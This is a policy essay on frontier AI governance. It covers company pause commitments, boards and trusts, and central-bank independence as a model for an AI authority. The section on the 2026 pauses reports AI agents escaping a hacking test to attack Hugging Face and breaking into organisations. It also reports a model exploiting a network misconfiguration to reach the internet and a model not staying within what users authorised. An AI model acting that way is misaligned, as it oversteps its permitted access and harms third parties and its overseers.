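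The FRONTIER Act is aimed more directly at the safety of frontier models and was introduced more than three months before the election. Trahan has been making it stricter since then. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build more advanced AI with little human involvement. Hardly any voters asked for that last provision. Public anger seems to have given Trahan more room to strengthen the bill, but she and Obernolte had already chosen its subject.

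She could still lose that room before the bill reaches a vote. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

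## Company promises to pause, and the boards and trusts meant to keep them

No American law requires a frontier developer to stop training a dangerous model. California makes the largest developers publish and follow a safety policy, but a company may rewrite its policy at any time if it publishes the new version and gives a reason. Whether a company pauses therefore depends on what it has promised and who inside the company can change that promise.

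### What Anthropic used to promise

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, committed the company to testing its models against capability thresholds, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. A model that crossed a threshold needed stronger safeguards against misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not put these safeguards in place at once, it could use a quicker substitute that gave the same level of assurance. If no substitute was good enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the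 risk was theft, delete the model's weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security was adequate.

Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

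### Pausing only with a lead

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his deadline in the Pentagon dispute. The reasons Anthropic gave for the change, however, concerned its competitors. The policy now makes any commitment to delay depend on what those competitors are doing. It applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

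| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
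| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown | None |

Anthropic's policy lists only the first three situations. It leaves out the last row, which describes the race dynamic that worries most researchers. In the 2013 model of an AI race, a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and Anthropic's policy includes something similar.

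The evidence it requires is also hard to get. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, no developer could easily claim a clear lead. The commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of showing strong safeguards, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41 percent.

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it says, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

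The argument is sound but incomplete. Gan's calculations also suggested that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all companies. But a company that stops can still influence others, for example by making it easier for a legislator to demand the same of its rivals. It can also avoid causing a disaster itself, which matters even if someone else might cause one later.

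### Was the old promise broken?

Someone at Anthropic who advocated the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. But it accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

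A critic replied on LessWrong, where *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also appeared, that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He wrote that they said this when he complained that Anthropic was breaking a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and that they told him to hold the company to its scaling policy instead. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless.

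The footnote supports Anthropic's defence, since a careful reader could have found it. But it also weakens the case for the rewrite, because the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a reckless rival appeared, and in February Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". The rewrite mainly shifted the burden of proof. Anthropic previously had to stop unless it could point to such a rival, but it may now continue unless it believes it is well ahead or has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful.

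Anthropic's promise to pause is a clear case of time inconsistency. A company gives up nothing by making such a promise while its models are far from dangerous, and the promise attracts employees and goodwill. It becomes harder to keep as the models approach the threshold for pausing, which is when Anthropic changed its promise. The company may well have been sincere both when it made the promise and when it changed it.

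Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that other companies' models already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders, must both approve the report. Under the old policy, the Trust was only consulted on changes and informed of decisions. Its new veto covers the argument that a company in a race would be most tempted to use, but it applies only if that argument played a "major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes the judgment calls about how to interpret the policy.

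Anthropic (2026) has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as it said it always had been. In the 8 July version, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations that its commitments do not cover. Employees and the public therefore know what to expect, but Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it and still comply.

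### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level, which could create a new kind of severe threat, also needs them during development.

OpenAI may adjust these safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

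As written, this is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, because OpenAI may respond only to something a rival has done, not merely to a belief that it has lost its own lead. OpenAI must also announce the change, which would give its employees and the press a chance to object.

The requirement to stay more careful than the careless rival is weaker than it sounds. If every developer adopted the same clause, all of them could lower their standards to just above the worst one's, and each could still truthfully claim to be more careful than a rival. The test of overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it becomes easier to pass as the number of dangerous models grows, because each new one adds less to the total risk.

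### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. A few weeks later, early evidence suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI was about to finish, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a statement of 18 August, gave these two developments as the reasons for the company's decision to slow down. Anthropic had meanwhile disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

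| Company | What it stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research use of its most advanced models with tools that could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face attack | Until each project passed a review |
| OpenAI | Internal work on Astra, from 7 August | Signs of Critical cyber ability | Until the work met stricter security rules |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Both | Two weeks |
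| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model got past network restrictions on 20 September | 11 days |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Developers use it to teach models to act on their own for long periods, so stopping it delays the products that companies most want to sell.

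These pauses are good evidence against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI did not give Help Net Security enough information for an outsider to estimate what they cost, but *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes significant costs and delays to research, and a new monitoring system that adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not resume work until it met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

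The halt to work on Astra was also roughly what OpenAI had promised, since its framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that on 18 August the remaining Astra projects were still waiting for more secure environments. But OpenAI was late in updating the framework. In 2025 it had expected to do so before any model reached the Critical level. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra might already have reached that level.

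On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model could, given suitable tools and access, find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI began releasing it two days later, with limits on its hacking abilities.

Less than three weeks after that, a research model in training used a mistake in the network's settings to get limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the resulting pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Associated Press had earlier linked the September pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

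OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, adds that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version. Press reports in September said that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what users authorised it to do.

No public evidence shows that an outside body ordered any of these pauses or had to agree before work resumed. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack but published its findings on 26 August, after OpenAI had announced its response. OpenAI said in November that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal safety group and that a committee of its nonprofit's board oversees them.

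Most of the pauses also followed accidents, some of which had harmed other companies. A developer whose software breaks into someone else's computers faces lawsuits and angry customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop. It has much less reason to pause over a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. The August halt to Astra is the best evidence that a company will pause over such a risk, because OpenAI acted on test results before Astra had harmed anyone. But OpenAI still had the Hugging Face attack fresh in mind.

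### Amodei asks for a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued for letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators whatever other companies did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match that commitment. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

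The essay follows the same logic as version 3.0. Anthropic will act alone on inspection, which barely slows it down, but it wants others to join before it gives up speed. Amodei likewise said in Davos in January that he favoured a pause by everyone but doubted that anyone could enforce it. This position also suits Anthropic commercially, since a company near the front loses little if everybody slows down together. A rival further back might see an agreed pace as a way to keep it behind.

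A private agreement among competitors to delay products could also break antitrust law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output. Companies could share safety findings with much less legal risk, but an agreed limit on training would probably need the government's approval. If Altman and Amodei agreed on a pace, each would still need a way to check on the other, and Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that these checks would have to be fast.

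### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Someone else in the company must be able to stop a chief executive who wants to break a promise to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic have both created unusual bodies for this purpose. The table applies the five questions to these bodies, using the terms each company published when it set up its current arrangement.

| | OpenAI's nonprofit board, November 2023 | OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, since October 2025 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
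|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members? | The board itself | The Foundation's board | Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors |
| Where does its money come from? | The nonprofit; independent directors held no shares | Mostly the Foundation's stake in OpenAI | Trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic |
| What is its mandate? | That AI benefits all of humanity | The same, with safety as the committee's task | AI for the long-term benefit of humanity |
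| What information can it get? | Mostly what management reported | Reports it requires from OpenAI's leaders | Risk reports, regular briefings and outside reviews on request |
| Do its decisions bind? | Yes, including dismissal of the chief executive | Yes, including a halt to a release | It elects directors, and can block some risk reports |

By these criteria the 2023 board was very independent. It controlled the company, chose its own members and answered to no shareholder. On 17 November it dismissed Altman because he was "not consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision.

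The decision lasted five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many had expected to sell shares soon at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have made those shares almost worthless. Altman returned as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

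The board had clear legal powers, but OpenAI was worth very little without its researchers, and no charter can oblige people to stay. The five questions do not cover this weakness. An investor in an AI company can offer its entire staff new jobs within days, an option a president does not have with a court that rules against him.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than many accounts suggest. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated the dismissal for OpenAI and, according to the company's summary, attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The board never gave the public a detailed explanation, which made it easy for employees to assume that it had none. More employees might have supported a board that published test results showing why a model was dangerous.

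### The Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 percent of a new for-profit company and can appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to be satisfied before the change went ahead, and they obtained written commitments. Under these commitments, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order OpenAI to hold back a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit its release. On safety questions, the for-profit's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

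The committee's power to block a release is more practical than the power the 2023 board used. Blocking one release would annoy investors but would not threaten anybody's job, so the committee could do it without risking the whole company. The role of the attorneys general also gives officials outside OpenAI some way to hold it to the arrangement.

The committee is less separate from the company than the chart suggests. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors, Altman among them, also sat on the for-profit's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The Foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's success. If a long pause reduced the company's value by $100 billion, the Foundation would lose about $26 billion that it might have spent on medical research or other good causes.

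Another difficulty is that much of what the committee learns comes through the Safety Advisory Group, the employees who assess each model's risks under OpenAI's framework. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and makes the final decision on its advice. He can also decide without that advice. The board can reverse these decisions, but it has to know about them first.

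### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect some of the company's directors but gives it no claim on profits. The number it elects was designed to grow over time, from one director of five to a majority. The trustees serve one-year terms and have no financial interest in Anthropic. Through the directors it elects, the Trust can influence the choice of a chief executive, who answers to the board, but it does not run the company or approve each model.

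Since April 2026 the trust has had more say over safety. It can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. This partly solves the trustees' information problem, because they no longer have to rely only on what Amodei and his staff tell them. Without a request from the trust, an outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an expert could not judge its conclusions.

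Anthropic can remove some of these protections, because its board approves changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and only has to consult the Trust. Directors elected by the Trust could block a change if they hold a majority. But they may not vote as the trustees would, because they have a duty to the company and its shareholders as well as to its public mission.

The Trust's own terms have a similar weakness. When Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the Trust gained power, but Anthropic did not give the figures. It called this provision a failsafe in case the experiment went wrong. A failsafe is reasonable, because a few trustees who choose their own successors could otherwise make a serious mistake that nobody could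 correct. But this one is controlled by shareholders, who could lose money in a pause, rather than by the public.

Supporters of elected control could object to all these bodies because nobody voted for the trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors, who claim to act for humanity. The objection would be strong if these bodies could impose a risk on the public that elected officials had rejected, but it is much weaker when they only make their own company more careful than the law requires.

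### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq in November 2026 makes some of this easier to see. A listed company in the United States must report a director's departure within four business days. If the director resigned over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, the company must describe the disagreement. It must also disclose changes to its charter and explain any proposal it puts to a shareholder vote. If OpenAI had been a listed company in 2023, investors would have learned more about what happened.

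A listing does not require a company to reveal that its chief executive overruled a safety team, unless the matter is important enough to investors that omitting it would make the company's other statements misleading. A listing does not oblige a company to pause either, but it may help shareholders who want a pause. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders in a private public benefit corporation need 2 percent of the shares to sue directors for neglecting that balance. In a listed one, $2 million worth is enough. Two percent of the shares Anthropic sold in November alone would cost $1.6 billion, so the listing lets many more people sue, including some who might do so because a pause went on too long.

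Listing could strengthen or weaken the Trust. Ordinary investors often do not vote, which makes a large majority hard to assemble. For example, if a change needed 75 percent of all votes and holders of 15 percent stayed away, about 88 percent of the remaining votes would have to be in favor. But a listed company's share price changes every few seconds, so employees who can sell their shares on the market will see at once what a delay costs them, and employees decided the outcome in 2023. OpenAI would face the same pressures if it listed.

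### Could safety staff have the protections of an independent agency?

A year after the OpenAI crisis, *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposed protecting people further down the company. The article, published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security, starts from how the US government insulates bodies such as the Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and a president may dismiss them only for stated causes such as neglect of duty.

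Caputo would give similar protection to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and to the team that tests its models. The chief executive could not dismiss their members for unwelcome findings. Both groups would report directly to the board, which would have to ratify their members' appointments. A separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. Other developers could do the same.

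He points out that in 2024 the chief executive controlled the group that was supposed to inform the board about the chief executive's decisions. The April 2025 framework did not fix this. It kept the one-year terms and states that the group cannot delay a decision.

His proposal would have helped with some of the problems in 2023. The directors complained that they could not trust what Altman told them. Protected officials could have given them a second account. If there was a safety problem, those officials could also have provided evidence to persuade employees of it. The board might also have taken a smaller step than dismissing Altman.

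Removal protection would not have changed the balance of power in the days that followed. Microsoft could still have offered jobs to the staff, and the staff would still have stood to lose their shares. Protection also does little for a safety researcher if the rest of the company has left, and it does not stop researchers from resigning when they are ignored. Caputo admits that institutions alone might not have been enough. He also reports that almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers left after the old board fell, and that the company largely dismantled their teams.

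The separate fund may therefore be the most useful part of the plan. Hegseth weakened the Pentagon's testing office by cutting its staff without changing its legal powers, and a chief executive could similarly weaken a safety team by giving its computers to another project. A fund would have to guarantee computing power as well as salaries. It should also pay safety officials in cash rather than shares, because someone with $2 million in company shares loses $200,000 if a delay reduces the price by 10 percent.

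The main drawback is that a protected official could mistakenly delay a useful medical model for months, and the chief executive could do little about it. The board could limit this by letting the official delay a release for only, say, 30 days, after which the directors would have to decide and publish their reasons. In government, protection from removal has faced constitutional objections because it limits an elected president. Those objections do not apply to a company, which can write the protection into its own charter, but whoever controls the charter can also delete it.

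## Central banks as a model for an independent AI authority

Because companies can delete their own safety rules, a rule may last longer if a public body enforces it. But the government that sets up the body faces pressure from elections and foreign rivals. Governments have faced a similar problem with inflation, because politicians who controlled interest rates were tempted to cut them before a vote. From the early 1990s, countries including New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom gave their central banks much more independence. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), these reforms drew heavily on research into time inconsistency.

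### Why sincere governments break promises

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a plan that is best today can stop being best later, even if nothing unexpected happens and the government wants only what its citizens want. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams there. People would stay away if they believed this, but they know that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist. They therefore build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams.

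Kydland and Prescott stress that this problem can arise even when the policymaker weighs the whole future correctly. By the time the decision arrives, people have already acted on what they expected, so keeping the promise can no longer influence them. Electing wiser leaders would not solve the problem, because they would also need a way to commit themselves.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a government promises to withdraw any model that fails a safety test, but hundreds of hospitals come to depend on a model before the test is finished. Withdrawing it would disrupt patients' care. A developer that foresees this has a reason to sign up hospitals quickly and deal with the test later.

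### The inflation example

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, applied the idea to inflation. In a simplified version of their model, society's loss in a given year is

½p² − k(p − expected p).

In this formula, p is inflation in percent, and expected p is the inflation that workers and employers assumed when they agreed on wages. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. If prices rise more than expected, wages fall relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire more workers. The number k is how much the government values each percentage point of surprise inflation.

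The government chooses p after people have agreed on wages, so it treats expected p as fixed. One more point of inflation then adds about p to the harm and k to the benefit, so the government raises inflation until p = k. With k = 4, the possible losses are as follows.

| | Public expects 0% | Public expects 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Government chooses 0% | 0 | 16 |
| Government chooses 4% | −8 | 8 |

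In a simple numerical example, a government that has promised zero inflation, and whose public believes it, can turn a loss of 0 into a gain of 8 by breaking its promise. But workers anticipate this, so they expect 4 percent inflation and ask for higher wages. If the government then kept inflation at zero, firms would be paying wages they could not afford, and the loss would be 16. The government therefore chooses 4 percent inflation, which creates no extra jobs and results in a loss of 8. If it had been unable to break its promise, the loss would have been 0.

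A government's concern for its reputation can help make its promise of low inflation credible. In Barro and Gordon's model, if the government breaks its promise, the public expects high inflation the following year, so the government must weigh a gain now against a loss later. With k = 4, a government that values next year 90 percent as much as this year can credibly promise inflation as low as about 0.2 percent, while one that values next year only half as much can go no lower than about 1.3 percent. A leader who may soon lose office therefore has more trouble making a believable promise. A war or a sudden shortage also makes the promise harder to keep, because it raises k.

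### Giving the decision to someone stricter

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the example, such a banker has a smaller k. A banker with k = 1 chooses inflation of 1 percent, the public expects it, and society's loss is ½ instead of 8. Society's own k is still 4, but it doesn't affect the loss because there is no surprise inflation.

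Without shocks, a banker with k = 0 would reduce the loss to 0. But real economies suffer shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, and a banker who cared only about inflation would let employment swing too much in response. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but limited weight. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (Debelle and Fischer, 1994) describes a later refinement by Susanne Lohmann, in which the government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. The government tolerates small disagreements, and the banker responds more strongly to large shocks.

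The law creating an independent central bank is also a promise, and legislators can repeal it. But repealing a law takes longer than pressuring a central banker by telephone, and it happens in public. Kydland and Prescott also saw a benefit in having rule changes take effect after a delay. If a change took effect only after two years, for example, a politician facing an election next spring would gain little from it.

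### From inflation to AI models

The same model can describe a government that has promised to hold back unsafe AI models.

| Term | Inflation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| p | Inflation | How far below the promised safety standard the government lets a model fall |
| ½p² | Harm from inflation | Expected harm from accidents and misuse |
| expected p | The inflation people assume when they agree on wages | How lax developers and foreign governments expect the government to be |
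| k | Value of the jobs gained from surprise inflation | Value of the votes, or of the lead over a rival, gained from unexpected laxity |
| Delegate with a smaller k | An inflation-averse central banker | An official who gains little from an election win or a lead over a rival |

Suppose the United States promises not to release models that fail a certain test, and China, believing this, holds back a model of its own. A president could then approve an American model that fails the test and gain a lead. China can foresee this, so it does not hold its model back. Both countries end up with riskier models, and neither is ahead. A close election or an impressive foreign model raises k, just as a war does in Barro and Gordon's model.

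The comparison with central banks fits pressure from rivals better than pressure from elections. Inflation creates no jobs once everyone expects it, but a useful AI model attracts investment and helps patients even if everyone expected it. In the simple inflation model, society loses nothing in the long run by keeping the promise of low inflation. Holding back an AI model can deprive people of real benefits, which is justified only if the model is dangerous enough. An AI authority with k = 0 would block any model that carried the slightest risk, so Rogoff's warning about an overly strict delegate matters even more for AI.

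### Did independence lower inflation?

Rich countries faced similar oil shocks in the 1970s, but their inflation rates differed widely. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports average inflation for the decade of 4.9 percent in Germany and 5.0 percent in Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks. Inflation averaged 12.6 percent in the United Kingdom and 14.1 percent in Spain.

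Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. They scored each central bank's independence from 1 to 4 by combining earlier measures of features such as who appoints the governor and whether the bank must lend to the government. Inflation was lower and steadier where central banks were more independent. Independence made little difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so it seemed to have almost no economic downside.

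The Congressional Research Service points out, however, that Alesina and Summers relied on scatter diagrams and did not control for other causes of inflation. They also combined years of fixed exchange rates, when central banks had less freedom to set policy, with later years of floating rates.

Later studies disagreed with one another. In 1997 Jeffrey Fuhrer used the same countries and scores and found that independence alone explained only about 8 percent of the variation in inflation. The relationship was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for other economic conditions. The same year, Campillo and Miron studied 18 high-income countries from 1973 to 1994 and found that independence had a large effect on inflation after controlling for political instability, openness to trade and income.

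In *Central bank independence*, Nagel (2026) concludes that most of the careful later studies still find that independence lowers inflation, though often by less than the early ones suggested. Nagel is president of Germany's central bank, so he has a stake in the answer, but he also cites less favourable results, including a study of more than 100 countries that found a significant effect in only a minority of them.

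Nagel also distinguishes between legal and actual independence. In developing countries, how often governors were replaced predicted inflation, but the wording of the law did not. However, high inflation may also cause governors to lose their jobs. Another study he cites found that appointments have become more political since 1980, even as central banks have gained more legal independence.

The details of the law may matter more than the general idea of independence. In his 2010 speech *When central banks buy bonds*, Posen reported that only two legal features predict inflation: whether the government can dismiss the governor without cause, and whether it can force the bank to buy its bonds. If this carries over to AI, Congress should worry less about the length of officials' terms than about whether a president can dismiss them without cause or order them to approve a model.

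Even a well-protected authority cannot stop a government from using its other powers. In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) describe a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose control of one policy may pursue the same goal through another. A president who could not make an AI authority approve a friendly company's model could still give the company military contracts or restrict its competitors' exports.

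### Who would defend an AI authority?

A more basic objection is that independence may not have caused low inflation. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that in some countries the financial sector strongly opposes inflation, and its lobbying produces both an independent central bank and low inflation. He tested this on 17 rich countries, then on a larger group that included 15 developing ones. Others argue more broadly that a public hostile to inflation will get low inflation and will also support an independent central bank.

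Posen also questioned whether central banks work as the theory suggests. If people believe an independent bank's promises, it should be able to lower inflation with less unemployment. In the evidence he cites, unemployment seemed to rise more when independent banks lowered inflation. Some people therefore lose from low inflation, and a central bank needs powerful supporters when those people complain.

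It is not clear who would defend an AI authority. Banks dislike inflation, and they supply central banks with expertise and some of their governors. In AI, the best-organised companies are the developers, who often profit from releasing products earlier. Insurers and banks that fear AI-assisted hacking might defend the authority, but many of them also want to use the latest models. Voters are worried about AI, but so far this has mostly led to rules on data centres. If Congress created an authority during a panic, it could therefore be weakened a few years later, when it delayed a popular product and no influential group defended it.

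### What an AI authority would measure

Governments publish inflation figures every month, and voters can compare them with their grocery bills. If a central bank's target is 2 percent and inflation reaches 8 percent, everyone can see that something has gone wrong. AI safety has no agreed measure, and a lack of disasters is weak evidence of it. Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly distinguish a good authority from a poor one, because the chance of that happening would be about 90 percent if the risk were 1 percent a year and still about 60 percent if the risk were 5 percent a year.

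Financial markets also react quickly when politicians put pressure on a central bank. Nagel describes research by two economists at his bank on President Trump's attacks on the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, since 2025. When the pressure rose, yields on government bonds fell, which suggests that investors expected lower interest rates. But share prices and the dollar also fell, while gold rose, and the economists think investors were losing confidence in American institutions. Expected inflation did not rise, so the research does not show that the attacks made people expect the Fed to lose control of prices. Still, the public could see a warning in the markets within hours. There might be no such warning for an AI authority, because if a president pressed it to approve a model, the developer's shares might well go up.

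Some parts of AI safety are measurable, such as how often attackers get past a model's safeguards and how long a developer takes to fix a flaw. Congress could use these figures to check part of an authority's work. But if officials had to meet targets based on these figures, they might neglect rarer and worse dangers that the figures did not cover.

### Closer to bank supervision than to interest rates

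A central bank's main tool is an interest rate that affects the whole economy. An AI authority would have to test particular models, inspect companies and sometimes stop a release. This is more like supervising banks, which many central banks also do, but their independence in supervision is much more controversial than their independence in setting interest rates.

Skinner argues in *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision* that the Fed's supervisors should not have the independence the Fed has in setting interest rates. Supervisors can make a bank hold more capital or ban a banker from the industry. Congress has not defined their main goals, "safety and soundness" and "financial stability", precisely enough to check whether supervisors are meeting them. One official, the vice chair for supervision, largely sets the agenda, whereas a committee of 12 votes on interest rates. Ben Bernanke,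 then Fed chairman, made a milder argument in 2010, that independence over monetary policy should not automatically extend to the Fed's other work. Jerome Powell, a later chairman, defended independent supervision, saying it reassures the public that politics does not influence the decisions.

Skinner also observes that the Fed's supervision has followed the president's agenda anyway. The Fed expanded supervision under Barack Obama, lightened it under Trump and paid more attention to climate risk under Joe Biden. She uses this to argue that supervision is part of a president's job. But it could equally mean that supervisors need more protection, so that an AI model that fails a biological weapons test in December doesn't pass in February just because a new president has taken office.

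According to Posen, a central bank loses some support when it supervises banks, because banks that resent its rules have less reason to defend it. An AI authority would have this problem from the start, since supervising developers would be its whole job.

Bank regulation may still offer a better model than the setting of interest rates. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, bases a system of early warnings and responses for AI on the banking reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Mehta's premise is that discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it. Since those reforms, a bank whose capital falls too low faces automatic limits on its dividends. A similar rule for AI might halt a model's release as soon as it failed a particular test, so that nobody had to make the decision in the week before an election. Such rules work badly when something unforeseen happens,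 which would probably be often in AI. Officials would therefore need some power to make exceptions, which would bring back some of the temptation to decide for electoral reasons.

### The democratic objection

Insulating a decision from elections also reduces voters' control over it. Katz and Miran (2024) write in *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes* that "political independence is inherently undemocratic." They mainly complain that the Fed dismissed rising prices as "transitory" before inflation reached its highest level in four decades, and that its leaders suffered no consequences. They also object that it kept buying mortgage bonds into 2022, after house prices had risen 20 percent in a year, which they see as a political choice to help one group of borrowers. The Cato Institute similarly complains that central banks' bond purchases enriched wealthy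 asset owners, while people with ordinary savings accounts earned almost nothing.

Katz and Miran would let the president dismiss the Fed's board members at will. To stop the president from controlling interest rates, they would also give the regional reserve banks more votes and have state governors choose those banks' directors. Miran later became Trump's chief economic adviser, but their argument for political accountability doesn't depend on who is president. It is also stronger for AI than for inflation, because almost everyone wants stable prices, while reasonable people disagree about how much risk from AI to accept for faster medical research.

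Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, replies to this objection in his 2018 book *Unelected Power*. He accepts that independent agencies are a problem for democracy and proposes strict conditions for creating them. The table applies some of the main conditions to central banks and to an AI authority.

| Tucker's condition | Interest rates | Releasing AI models |
|---|---|---|
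| Legislators can set a clear goal and check the results | Largely met | Possible for a few specific dangers |
| The public's preferences are fairly settled | Mostly met | Met for preventing mass death, but not for how much to give up for it |
| Politicians would find it hard to keep the promise themselves | Met | Met |
| Experts expect the agency's tools to work | Mostly met | Doubtful, because tests miss dangers |
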